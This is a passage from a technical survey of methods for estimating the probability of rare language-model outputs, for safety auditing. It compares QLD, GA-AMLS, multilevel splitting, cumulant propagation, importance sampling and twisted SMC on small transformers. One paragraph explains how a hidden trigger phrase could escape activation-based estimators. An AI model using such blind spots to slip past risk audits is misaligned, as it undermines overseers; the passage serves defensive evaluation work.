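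4. Split each whitened activation into a, its component along d, and b, the remainder, which is perpendicular to d.
5. Add every a to every b and report the share of the n² sums for which the target token has the highest logit.

Suppose, for example, that the target event occurs when the contributions of a and b add up to at least 6. Three runs of the model give the pairs (4, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 3). Their totals are 3, 1 and 2, so the naive sampling estimate is zero. Pairing each a value with each b value gives nine totals. Only one of them, 4 + 3 = 7, is at least 6, so the QLD estimate is 1/9.

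Whitening makes distance from the origin a measure of how unusual an activation is. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, the probability density at a point u would be proportional to exp(−|u|²/2), and the shortest accepting vector would be the most likely activation that produces the target token. Finding that vector means minimizing its length subject to 48,261 linear conditions, one for each competing token. Parulekar and Liu found that the public code for this step wrongly treated some conditions as violated when the point satisfied them by a small margin. With the corrected code, QLD performs better than in Wu and Hilton's published results.

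The n² sums require only n runs of the model. A program doesn't have to check each sum separately, because the a parts all lie along one line and differ only in their position on it. For a given b, each competing token puts an upper or lower limit on the positions at which the target token wins, so the winning positions form a single interval. The program can sort the a parts once and then, for each b, count how many fall inside the interval. With Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 runs, QLD evaluates 4.3 billion synthetic activations, as many as the real runs used to compute their reference probabilities.

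### How many runs the split saves

The number of runs QLD saves depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the target event. If a alone determines whether the event occurs, swapping the b parts has no effect. QLD then needs about 1/p runs to produce one occurrence, the same as naive sampling. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is about 10⁹ runs.

Suppose that the event requires an unusual a and an equally unusual b. Each then has to be about a one-in-√(1/p) value, or one in 32,000. About 32,000 runs should produce one of each, almost certainly on different inputs, and QLD combines them. For an uneven split, Wu and Hilton give p^(−5/9), or 10⁵ runs. This exponent follows if both parts are Gaussian and one has twice the standard deviation of the other. QLD thus keeps most of its advantage when the split is moderately uneven. Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 runs lies between the two figures.

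The direction d of the shortest accepting vector works for this purpose because the target token has thousands of competitors. Although a is the component that points most directly at the target, b determines which other tokens have high logits and so how far along d the activation must go to produce the target. With only one competitor, the accepting region would be everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to d, so b would have no effect and this choice of direction would be useless.

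These run counts are rough estimates of when the first hits appear. An accurate estimate takes many more runs, because the synthetic activations are not independent. A single extreme a part combines with many b parts, so hits come in clusters. For two Gaussian parts with an even split and p = 10⁻⁹, a relative error of 10% takes roughly 10⁸ runs, compared with 10¹¹ for naive sampling.

### What the independence assumption costs

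Wu and Hilton point out that QLD's accuracy plateaus as the number of samples n grows. The estimate converges to the probability that the event would have if a and b were independent. If they aren't, this probability differs from p, and more samples don't remove the difference.

Whitening removes correlation but not every form of dependence. Suppose a and b are both near zero on most inputs, but on one input in 1,000 both are large, and their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. They are uncorrelated because the positive and negative products cancel. If the target event requires both to be large and positive, its true probability is 1/4,000. Each is large and positive on one input in 2,000, so QLD multiplies these two probabilities and gets 1/4,000,000, which is 1,000 times too low.

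QLD can also overestimate the probability. If some inputs make a large and others make b large, but no input does both, the true probability is zero, yet QLD still gives a positive estimate. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, QLD mostly overestimated, and the overestimates were greatest for the rarest tokens.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 as a way to estimate how many particles pass through a material. It requires a score s(x) that measures how close an input is to triggering the event, with s(x) ≥ 0 when the event occurs. For a series of increasing levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, where the last level is 0, the probability of the event is a product:

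p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)].

Each factor can be large enough to measure by counting, even if p is tiny. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs and the hundredth-highest score is −9. The first level is then −9 and the first factor is 0.1. The tester discards the 900 inputs with lower scores and copies the other 100 at random until there are 1,000 again. To spread the copies out, the tester applies a series of random Metropolis–Hastings steps to each one, rejecting any step that would take the score below −9. The result is approximately a fresh sample of 1,000 inputs from the top-scoring tenth of the input distribution. The hundredth-highest score among them might be −7, which becomes the second level.

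If 370 of the 1,000 inputs have a score of at least 0 after six such rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.37 = 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. With perfectly fresh samples in each round, its relative error would be about 24%. Naive sampling needs about 49 million runs to reach the same error. Multilevel splitting needs about six million if every copy takes 1,000 steps in every round, which is only eight times fewer. But an event that is a million times rarer takes just six more rounds, for a total of about 12 million runs and an error of 33%. Naive sampling would need more than 10¹³ runs to match that.

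In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often a random small change to an image would make a neural network misclassify it. They scored each sample by subtracting the logit of the right class from the highest logit among the wrong classes, and kept the top-scoring tenth at each level.

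The first test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already shown by formal verification that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172 and of none of the others. Naive sampling missed eight of the rarest, even with 10¹⁰ samples, and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for multilevel splitting. On image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, the method agreed with naive sampling wherever naive sampling could produce an estimate. Larger images and rarer events required more steps per level.

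If the event is impossible, the levels rise more and more slowly and never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the true probability is below the threshold. The levels lead to the event only if inputs with higher scores tend to be closer to it. A trigger surrounded by inputs with low scores could be missing from the first sample, and later samples would then move away from it.

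### GA-AMLS: splitting in activation space

A slight change to every pixel of an image usually changes the score only slightly, so random steps work well. Text has no equivalent, since replacing one token can completely change what the model does. Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), avoids this problem by applying multilevel splitting to activations, which can change by any amount, however small.

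The method starts from 65,536 real activations and whitens them as QLD does. The score is the logit margin, which is the target token's logit minus the highest competing logit. Scoring a new activation takes only the model's last two operations, a rescaling called LayerNorm and the unembedding, so the method doesn't have to run the full model again.

The random steps in GA-AMLS use a fitted distribution that specifies how likely each activation is, which Parulekar and Liu call the prior. It treats each of the 512 whitened coordinates as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This has a similar shape to a normal distribution but much heavier tails. A value above 6 has a probability of about one in 1,100, compared with one in a billion for a standard normal distribution. Parulekar and Liu chose the Student-t prior because the loss, a measure of error,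 was typically about five times as high with a normal prior in their tuning tests.

Each step from an activation u proposes

u′ = u + h · ∇log π(u) + √(2h) · ξ,

where π is the prior, h is the step size and ξ is random Gaussian noise. The gradient ∇log π(u) points towards more likely activations, so this term pulls u back towards ordinary values. It contains no information about the target token. The target enters only through the levels, because the method rejects any step that takes the logit margin below the current one. A Metropolis–Hastings test then accepts or rejects the remaining steps so that the activations follow the prior restricted to that level. Statisticians call this procedure the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. In Parulekar and Liu's tuning tests it produced better estimates than purely random steps, even when the random version took twice as many.

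GA-AMLS follows 2,000 activations at a time, keeps the top 40% at each level, and takes 900 steps per level. With these settings, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and 40 million score calculations. Although each calculation is small, an estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as one from QLD.

### When the fitted activations are wrong

GA-AMLS estimates the probability of the target event under the prior, so even a perfect run gives the wrong answer if the prior doesn't match the real activations. The mismatch matters most in the tails, where there is no data to check it.

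Parulekar and Liu tested this on the two-layer model by varying the prior and counting how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Of their three input distributions, hexadecimal strings were the hardest. For these, 92% of the estimates were that low with a Gaussian prior, 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with the default of five, and none with three, which gives the heaviest tails. The choice of prior made little difference for the other two distributions.

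Each input distribution had only 12 target tokens, with one run per token, so 8% is a single token. The difference between five and three degrees of freedom is therefore weak evidence, but the difference between one failure and 11 is hard to attribute to chance. Having too few steps per level seems unlikely to explain low estimates, because in the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, the scores became nearly unrelated to their earlier values within a few dozen steps.

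The default prior also treats the coordinates as independent, so GA-AMLS partly shares the problem that limits QLD. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this but argue that their version of the assumption is explicit and easier to replace. When they tried a prior in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together, the one remaining severe underestimate on hexadecimal strings disappeared.

A more basic problem is that an activation may not correspond to any input. The possible prompts produce only a finite set of activations in a continuous 512-dimensional space. GA-AMLS can reach a point outside this set where the target token has the highest logit and count it as a hit, so its estimate can be positive even when the target event is impossible. Fitting the prior to real activations keeps the method near plausible values but cannot rule this out. QLD has the same weakness, since its sums may not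 correspond to any input either.

Both methods also rely on ordinary inputs to measure how the activations vary. Suppose a trigger phrase activates a part of the model that is inactive on all 65,536 sampled inputs. The recorded activations would not show the phrase's effect. QLD and GA-AMLS would still produce an estimate, but it would be based on the variation among ordinary prompts and would be close to the true probability only by luck. Detecting such a mechanism would require a method that also examines the earlier layers, where the model processes the trigger.

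### Following a distribution through the whole network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues follow the distribution of activations through every layer of a network without running it on any inputs. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton, though Hilton worked on both papers.) They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simpler than language models. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each resulting number. Their main experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

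Their method, cumulant propagation, describes a distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method starts from the known cumulants of the input and updates them at each operation:

1. When the network multiplies by a weight matrix, the new cumulants follow from the old ones by an exact formula, because each new number is a weighted sum of the previous ones.
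2. When the network applies ReLU, the method approximates the new cumulants by expanding the function in a series of polynomials and keeping only the first terms.

For a single neuron, the second step can be simple. If the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and calculating them takes no samples. Across a layer, the method also has to track how neurons vary together. Including third-order cumulants for 256 neurons means tracking about 17 million combinations, although a more compact representation reduces the work.

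Higher-order cumulants matter especially for rare events. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 3 standard deviations with probability 0.00135. A slight skew in the distribution (a skewness of 0.1) raises this probability by roughly 44%, and the effect grows further out in the tail.

Wu and colleagues proved that their best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but they also tested ReLU networks with a width of 256. With two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the version that used fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.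 These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, most of which goes to minor operations in the current code.

To test rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as naive sampling uses for 5,695 runs. Sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability is below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, about 2 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%, compared with a calculated 1,000% for naive sampling. It remained better than every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1 in 5,695.

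These results come from untrained networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The accuracy depends on the weights being random. In a wide random network, each neuron sums many small, nearly independent contributions, so the distributions stay close to Gaussian and a few cumulants describe them well. Training coordinates the weights, which can create dependence that a few cumulants don't capture. Language models also take sequences of tokens rather than Gaussian inputs, and the distribution of those sequences usually has no simple formula.

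In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using cumulant propagation to estimate the average error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because the method is only reliable for random weights, and the small network's weights stop being random as it learns. To handle trained networks, they propose separating the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder. Identifying the structured part will probably require a record of the training process as well as the final weights.

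## The methods compared on one-, two- and four-layer transformers

Wu and Hilton tested ITGIS, MHIS, GLD and QLD on trained language models small enough that the estimates could be checked by counting. The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best. In 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the test with corrected code, a new method (GA-AMLS) and different scoring, and the methods that work on activations did best. Most of the disagreement comes from how each pair treated estimates of zero.

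### The benchmark

The three models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. Each layer brings information from earlier positions in the text into each position and then transforms it. All three models have a width of 512, so they represent each position as a list of 512 numbers. Their training data was web text and Python code.

Wu and Hilton wrote eight input distributions, all with independent tokens. Hex produces strings of random hexadecimal characters, such as "aa5acbf6aad4". Caps starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capitals and punctuation, such as "ESOTTULEBOV.,WR!!". The others include random English words, random Spanish words and icl (in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt). As Hilton said in his talk, distributions with independent tokens cannot be very rich.

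The comparison used up to 256 target tokens for each model and input distribution, chosen at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu list 2,048 targets for the one-layer model, 1,951 for the two-layer model and 1,927 for the four-layer model. The reference probabilities come from 2³² samples, whereas each method could run the model roughly 2¹⁶ times per estimate.

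To avoid overfitting, Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only when the methods were final. They also tuned the temperatures of ITGIS and MHIS on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Parulekar and Liu followed the same rules for GA-AMLS, which did at least as well on the four held-out distributions as on the four development distributions.

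### Itakura–Saito loss

Wu and Hilton measured the error of each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a reference probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 0 if the estimate is exactly right, and it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tenfold error costs the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. An estimate that is ten times too low has a ratio of 10 and costs 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. An estimate that is ten times too high has a ratio of 0.1 and costs 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. (A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's summary has the ratio upside down, which would make overestimates the expensive ones.)

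Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a tester minimizes the expected loss by reporting their true expectation. Suppose the tester thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The report with the lowest expected loss is the average, 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the loss were the squared error of the logarithm, a common alternative, the best report would be 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times lower.

The importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero, which have an infinite loss. A single zero among 256 tokens would have made a method's average loss infinite.

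### The fitted correction and the constant baseline

To get around this, Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate before scoring it. They replaced an estimate x with

a·xᶜ + b,

and chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to make the loss as small as possible. A positive b turns every zero into the same small positive number. The other two constants remove systematic errors. If a method's estimates are always 100 times too high, setting a to 0.01 makes them perfect. If they are spread over too wide a range on a logarithmic scale, a value of c below 1 compresses them.

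Wu and Hilton took the constants from the reference probabilities using leave-one-out cross-validation, so each token's constants are fitted on all the other tokens. This prevents overfitting, but it requires a few hundred similar events whose probabilities are already known.

The correction also explains why the baseline for naive sampling is a constant. With 65,536 runs, naive sampling would return zero for about 94% of the targets if these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The correction turns those zeros into b, so naive sampling gives the same answer for all of them. Hilton described it as "basically just like guessing a constant". Using a constant slightly understates how well naive sampling performs, because it would get a hit on some of the more common tokens.

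The best constant estimate under Itakura–Saito loss is the average of the reference probabilities, and its loss is the logarithm of the ratio of their arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. For targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the best constant is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and its loss is about 2.4. A method that scores no better than this is no more accurate under this loss than giving every token the same estimate.

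### What Wu and Hilton found

The table gives each method's average loss on the four-layer model. The last two columns convert each loss into an error of constant size, which is easier to interpret.

| Method | Average loss | Same loss if every estimate were too low by a factor of | Or too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (naive sampling) | 2.62 | 5.3 | 36 |
| GLD | 2.48 | 5.1 | 31 |
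| QLD | 2.16 | 4.7 | 23 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 4.4 | 18 |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 3.8 | 11 |

GLD is barely better than the constant, which suggests that a normal curve fitted to the logit gap gives little information about its tail. QLD is somewhat better, and both importance sampling methods are better still, but the differences are modest. Even after a correction that uses the reference probabilities, MHIS has the same loss as a method whose estimates are all 11 times too high.

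The Alignment Research Center had hoped to show the value of looking inside the model, so these results were awkward for it. Hilton said that black-box methods, here meaning the two importance sampling methods, were "kind of in the lead", though he added that the label is loose because both use gradients. In the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, David Matolcsi, who contributed to the theoretical work, called it a negative result for the agenda, though not a conclusive one. More advanced sampling methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done even better, but the center says it didn't try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

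The averages hide large differences between input distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on icl, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. On Spanish words, ITGIS had the lower loss, 1.66 compared with 2.19 for MHIS. A tester who chose between them based on one input distribution could easily choose the wrong one for another.

ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and more likely to respond to combinations of tokens. This seems plausible, since ITGIS scores each position separately, and Parulekar and Liu's results fit it. They scored both methods without a fitted correction, and MHIS had the lower loss on two of the eight input distributions with the one-layer model, two with the two-layer model and six with the four-layer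 model. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by checking whether the tokens on which ITGIS fails are the ones that depend on combinations.

### Scoring the estimates without a correction

Parulekar and Liu object to the fitted correction because it requires reference probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. A tester who could measure them would not need an estimator, so Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates. Their plots show that ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD and GA-AMLS avoid this.

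Importance sampling can return an estimate of zero even though it is proven to be unbiased. For example, a method that returns zero in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 times the true value in the other run is right on average, but a tester who runs it once will most likely see a zero.

To score zeros, Parulekar and Liu needed a loss that stays finite. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss adds up a cost along the line from the estimate to the reference probability:

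loss = p^(α−2−γ) × ∫ |t − p| · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running between p̂ and p.

At each point t, the cost is the distance from the reference probability multiplied by a weight that grows as t approaches zero. The user chooses three settings:

- α controls how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 the two cost the same, and at higher values underestimates cost more.
- γ gives extra weight to rare events. At γ = 0, the same relative error costs about the same at every probability. At γ = 1, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much.
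- ε is a tiny number that keeps the weight finite at t = 0, and so also the loss of a zero estimate.

The SPB loss includes older losses as special cases. With γ and ε at zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 0 gives half the squared error, multiplied by a factor that depends on p. At α = 1.5, with ε still at zero, the loss for an estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of m is 2√m + 2/√m − 4. This makes it easy to compare the two settings Parulekar and Liu use most.

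| Size of the error | α = 1.5, too low or too high | α = 2, too low | α = 2, too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.0 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 16 | 94 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times | 59 | 992 | 5.9 |

At α = 2, the imbalance between the penalties for low and high estimates grows quickly with the size of the error. One estimate that is 1,000 times too low adds as much to the loss as 168 estimates that are 1,000 times too high.

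Parulekar and Liu prove that a small enough ε barely affects the loss for errors up to a chosen maximum size, but this guarantee doesn't extend to zero estimates. With α = 1.5 and their ε of 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the loss for a zero estimate is about 30 if the reference probability is 10⁻⁹, about 330 if it is 10⁻⁷, and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. A larger ε would reduce these losses. The losses of ITGIS and MHIS therefore depend heavily on the arbitrary choice of ε, and Parulekar and Liu found that they fall steeply as ε increases.

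### How the ranking depends on the loss

The next table gives the average losses of the raw estimates over the eight input distributions, with γ = 0.

| Model and setting | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, α = 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Two layers, α = 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Four layers, α = 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| One layer, α = 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
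| Two layers, α = 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers, α = 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally (α = 1.5), GA-AMLS has the lowest loss on the one- and four-layer models and is nearly level with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more (α = 2), QLD is clearly better on all three. The individual combinations of model and input distribution show the same reversal, with GA-AMLS winning 20 of the 24 at α = 1.5 and QLD winning all 24 at α = 2.

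QLD's estimates are nearly always too high, but the loss penalizes overestimates only lightly at α = 2. GA-AMLS's estimates are centered closer to the reference probabilities but are more scattered, and a few are far too low. Those few underestimates dominate GA-AMLS's average loss at α = 2, but not at α = 1.5.

Most of the extreme underestimates come from the hex distribution. On the two-layer model, hex accounts for two thirds of GA-AMLS's total loss at α = 1.5 and 93% at α = 2. Without hex, GA-AMLS and QLD are no longer nearly tied at α = 1.5, with average losses of 19 and 52 respectively. A prior with heavier tails reduced the number of severe underestimates on hex, so GA-AMLS may be able to improve there.

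Raising γ from 0 to 1 at α = 2 reduces QLD's lead but doesn't remove it. The extra weight falls on the rarest tokens, where QLD's overestimates are largest. For an audit of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 and a γ of 1 or 2, because a false alarm there is much less serious than a missed danger.

The loss at a high α mostly measures whether a method avoids severe underestimates. There are trivial ways to do that, so a good result there does not by itself show that QLD is the safer choice when a missed danger would be a disaster. For example, reporting a probability of 1 for every token would give a loss of between 10.5 and 19.7 per token at α = 2, which is far better than GA-AMLS's average on any of the models and better than QLD's on two of them. Estimates that are always much too high also don't help a developer tell which of two models is safer or whether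 a fix has worked.

### Weighing the two verdicts

Wu and Hilton's scoring measures how much information a method's estimates contain after systematic errors are removed. A zero from MHIS is useful here because it suggests that the token is one of the rarer ones, and the correction assigns it a suitably small probability. Parulekar and Liu's scoring measures how accurate an estimate is when a tester has nothing to calibrate it against, so a zero is one of the worst possible answers. Both findings are probably true.

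The second test is closer to reality for someone who wants the probability of one dangerous output, because they have one model, one event and no list of 255 similar events with known probabilities. But it is too harsh on the importance sampling methods, because a sensible tester would not take a zero to mean that the event is impossible. They would report that the search found nothing, or give some small figure chosen in advance. Wu and Hilton replace zeros with the best value chosen in hindsight, while Parulekar and Liu take them almost literally. A fairer test would lie between these two, and the results for different values of ε give some idea of what it would show. As ε varied over four orders of magnitude, GA-AMLS kept the lowest loss at α = 1.5 on the one- and four-layer models, but at the largest values the importance sampling methods changed position relative to the others.

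QLD's errors are larger for rarer tokens, so a correction calibrated on tokens common enough to count would remove only a small part of the error on rare ones. On the one-layer model, QLD's loss at α = 1.5 is 14 for tokens with reference probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same as if every estimate were 80 times too high. For the rarest tokens, below about 5 × 10⁻⁹, the loss is 139, which corresponds to estimates about 5,000 times too high.

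Repeating the estimate gives little warning of these errors, because five runs can agree closely and all be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times each on 264 targets. The standard deviation between runs on the same token was typically at most 0.1 on a log₁₀ scale, or about 26%. The errors varied much more from token to token, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 3.1 for GA-AMLS and between 0.6 and 1.8 for QLD. A standard deviation of 3.1 is a factor of more than 1,000.

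The raw losses are also high in absolute terms. All the reference probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a constant guess of 10⁻⁷, which requires running no model, is never wrong by more than a factor of 100. Its loss at α = 1.5 never exceeds 16.2, and would average about 4.6 if the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The lowest average in the table is 17, and the lowest loss that GA-AMLS achieved on any single combination of model and input distribution is 6.2. Parulekar and Liu do not include a constant guess among their baselines.

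This comparison is unfair in one respect, because the guess relies on knowing the range from which the researchers picked the tokens, and someone testing for an unknown event wouldn't have such a range. The averages also depend heavily on the worst errors, so a method can have a high loss and still be roughly right on most tokens. GA-AMLS's scatterplots suggest that many of its estimates are roughly right. But the comparison still shows that none of these methods can yet be trusted to estimate an individual event's probability to the right order of magnitude, even on models with four layers or fewer.

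Wu and Hilton's published results for QLD come from code with an error that has since been corrected, so the error may explain part of QLD's gap of 0.24 to ITGIS on the four-layer model. The gap to MHIS is larger, at 0.68, and finding out how much of it remains would require a rerun with the fitted correction.

### Noise in the reference probabilities

The reference probabilities come from naive sampling, so they contain errors too. Their relative standard error is 4.8% at 10⁻⁷, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 48% at 10⁻⁹, where each estimate is based on only about four hits.

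The noise is too small to explain the main results. On a log₁₀ scale, its standard deviation is at most about 0.19 even for the rarest group of targets, well below the spread of the methods' errors. A small relative error of δ adds about δ²/2 to the Itakura–Saito loss, so a perfect estimate for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would typically have a loss of about 0.1, compared with 1.48 for MHIS on the four-layer model.

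The way tokens enter the benchmark also introduces a slight bias. A reference probability of at least 10⁻⁹ requires at least five hits, and some tokens reach five by luck. A token whose true probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of doing so. Its reference probability is then at least 2.3 times too high, so an accurate method would appear to underestimate the token's probability.

Noise and bias matter most when two methods are close, so Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison without the least reliable targets. They pooled the tokens with at least 50 hits, which limits the relative error to about 14%. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS has a lower average loss than QLD on the one-layer model (17 versus 37) and the four-layer model (23 versus 27). On the two-layer model, QLD now has the lower loss, at 31 versus 51 for GA-AMLS. They therefore do not claim that GA-AMLS is better at every level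 of rarity.

The advantage of GA-AMLS is largest for rare tokens. For tokens with between 50 and 200 hits, which have probabilities between about 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, its loss is less than half of QLD's on all three models. For tokens with more than 2,000 hits, QLD is better on the two- and four-layer models. Part of this pattern may come from the loss function. The ε caps the penalty for a severe underestimate, with a much lower cap for rare tokens than for common ones, but it doesn't cap the penalty for an overestimate. In the rarest group, with 5 to 20 hits, a method that always estimated zero would score between about 33 and 69, which is better than QLD's 95 to 139. GA-AMLS is better than both, with a score of 18 or 19, but the loss penalizes QLD more for overestimating rare tokens than it would penalize a method that underestimated them equally badly.

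### Unequal computing costs

Wu and Hilton gave every method about the same number of model runs, but the methods can still differ in how much computing they take. On the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured median times per target token of 1.3 seconds for QLD, 72 seconds for ITGIS, 132 seconds for MHIS and 408 seconds for GA-AMLS.

QLD is fast partly because it can use the same 65,536 activations for every target token, and its 1.3 seconds doesn't include the time to collect them. GA-AMLS also reuses them, but its many steps at each level take far longer. ITGIS and MHIS start a new search for each token. QLD may be the only practical choice of the four for screening thousands of possible outputs.

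One GA-AMLS estimate takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, while the forward passes in one ITGIS estimate take about 2.3 × 10¹³. With the operations in one GA-AMLS estimate, naive sampling could run the model roughly eight million times. It can also count all the target tokens in the same runs, whereas GA-AMLS needs a separate estimate for each token. For 256 tokens, GA-AMLS uses as many operations as about two billion plain runs, which is half the number that Wu and Hilton used for their reference probabilities. GA-AMLS compares better on running time, taking less than six times as long as ITGIS.

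Eight million runs would produce an output with a probability of 10⁻⁶ about eight times, which is enough for a rough estimate without any assumptions about activations. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing the output even once.

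## Rare completions of a fixed prompt: sampling from an altered model

The estimators compared so far treat the prompt as random and use argmax decoding. Importance sampling also works when the prompt is fixed and the completion is random. The proposal distribution is then a copy of the model, altered so that the target event is common.

The importance weights are easier to calculate here than for real prompts because a language model gives the exact probability of every completion. The tester samples a completion from the altered model, runs it through both models, and divides its probability under the original model by its probability under the altered one. The tester must calculate the original model's probabilities at the temperature for which they want to estimate the risk.

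### Small differences multiply

A model generates a completion one token at a time, so the importance weight of a completion with L tokens is a product of L ratios:

w(y) = Π p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁), multiplied over t = 1 to L.

Here p is the original model's probability for the next token and q is the altered model's. The prompt contributes no factors, however long it is, because it is fixed.

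If the ratio is 1.05 at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000, and if it is 0.95 at each token, the weight is about 1/28,000. Two completions can therefore have weights that differ by a factor of 500 million, even though the two models' probabilities for each token differ by no more than about 5%.

In practice the ratios fluctuate and partly cancel. Suppose their logarithms vary independently from token to token, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 200 tokens, the uneven weights raise the number of samples needed by a factor of only 1.6. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor is about 3,000, and doubling the length to 400 tokens squares it, to about nine million. A good altered model should therefore differ from the original only where the change makes the target event more likely.

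### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

One way to control the weights is to correct the sample during generation. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended many completions in parallel and regularly replaced the unpromising ones with copies of the promising ones. Multilevel splitting is similar but scores whole inputs.

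The method needs a twist function ψ, which estimates how likely an unfinished completion is to end in the target event. After each new token, the completion gets the weight

wₜ = [ p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] × ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁.

If a token raises the estimated chance of the event from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and p equals q, the weight is 100. Resampling then makes about 100 times as many copies of this completion as of one with a weight of 1. At the last token, the yes-or-no test for the event replaces ψ. The estimated probability is the product of the average weights from all steps.

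Zhao and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased even with a poor twist function, though it will be noisy. The ideal twist is the true probability that the event will follow from the text so far. As Yang and colleagues point out, its value before the first token is the probability the tester wants to estimate, so the ideal twist has to be learned approximately. For a yes-or-no event, the training method Zhao and colleagues propose needs completions in which the event occurs, which are hard to get when the event is rare.

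Yang and colleagues tried a variant that replaces the learned twists with a score from short look-ahead continuations. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling, because resampling filled the batch with copies of a few high-scoring beginnings. This is only weak evidence against the full method, which uses learned twists.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also shifts samples towards promising beginnings of completions, but its method draws every token from the original model and involves no training. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks with both small and large models.

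### Steering the model towards the behavior

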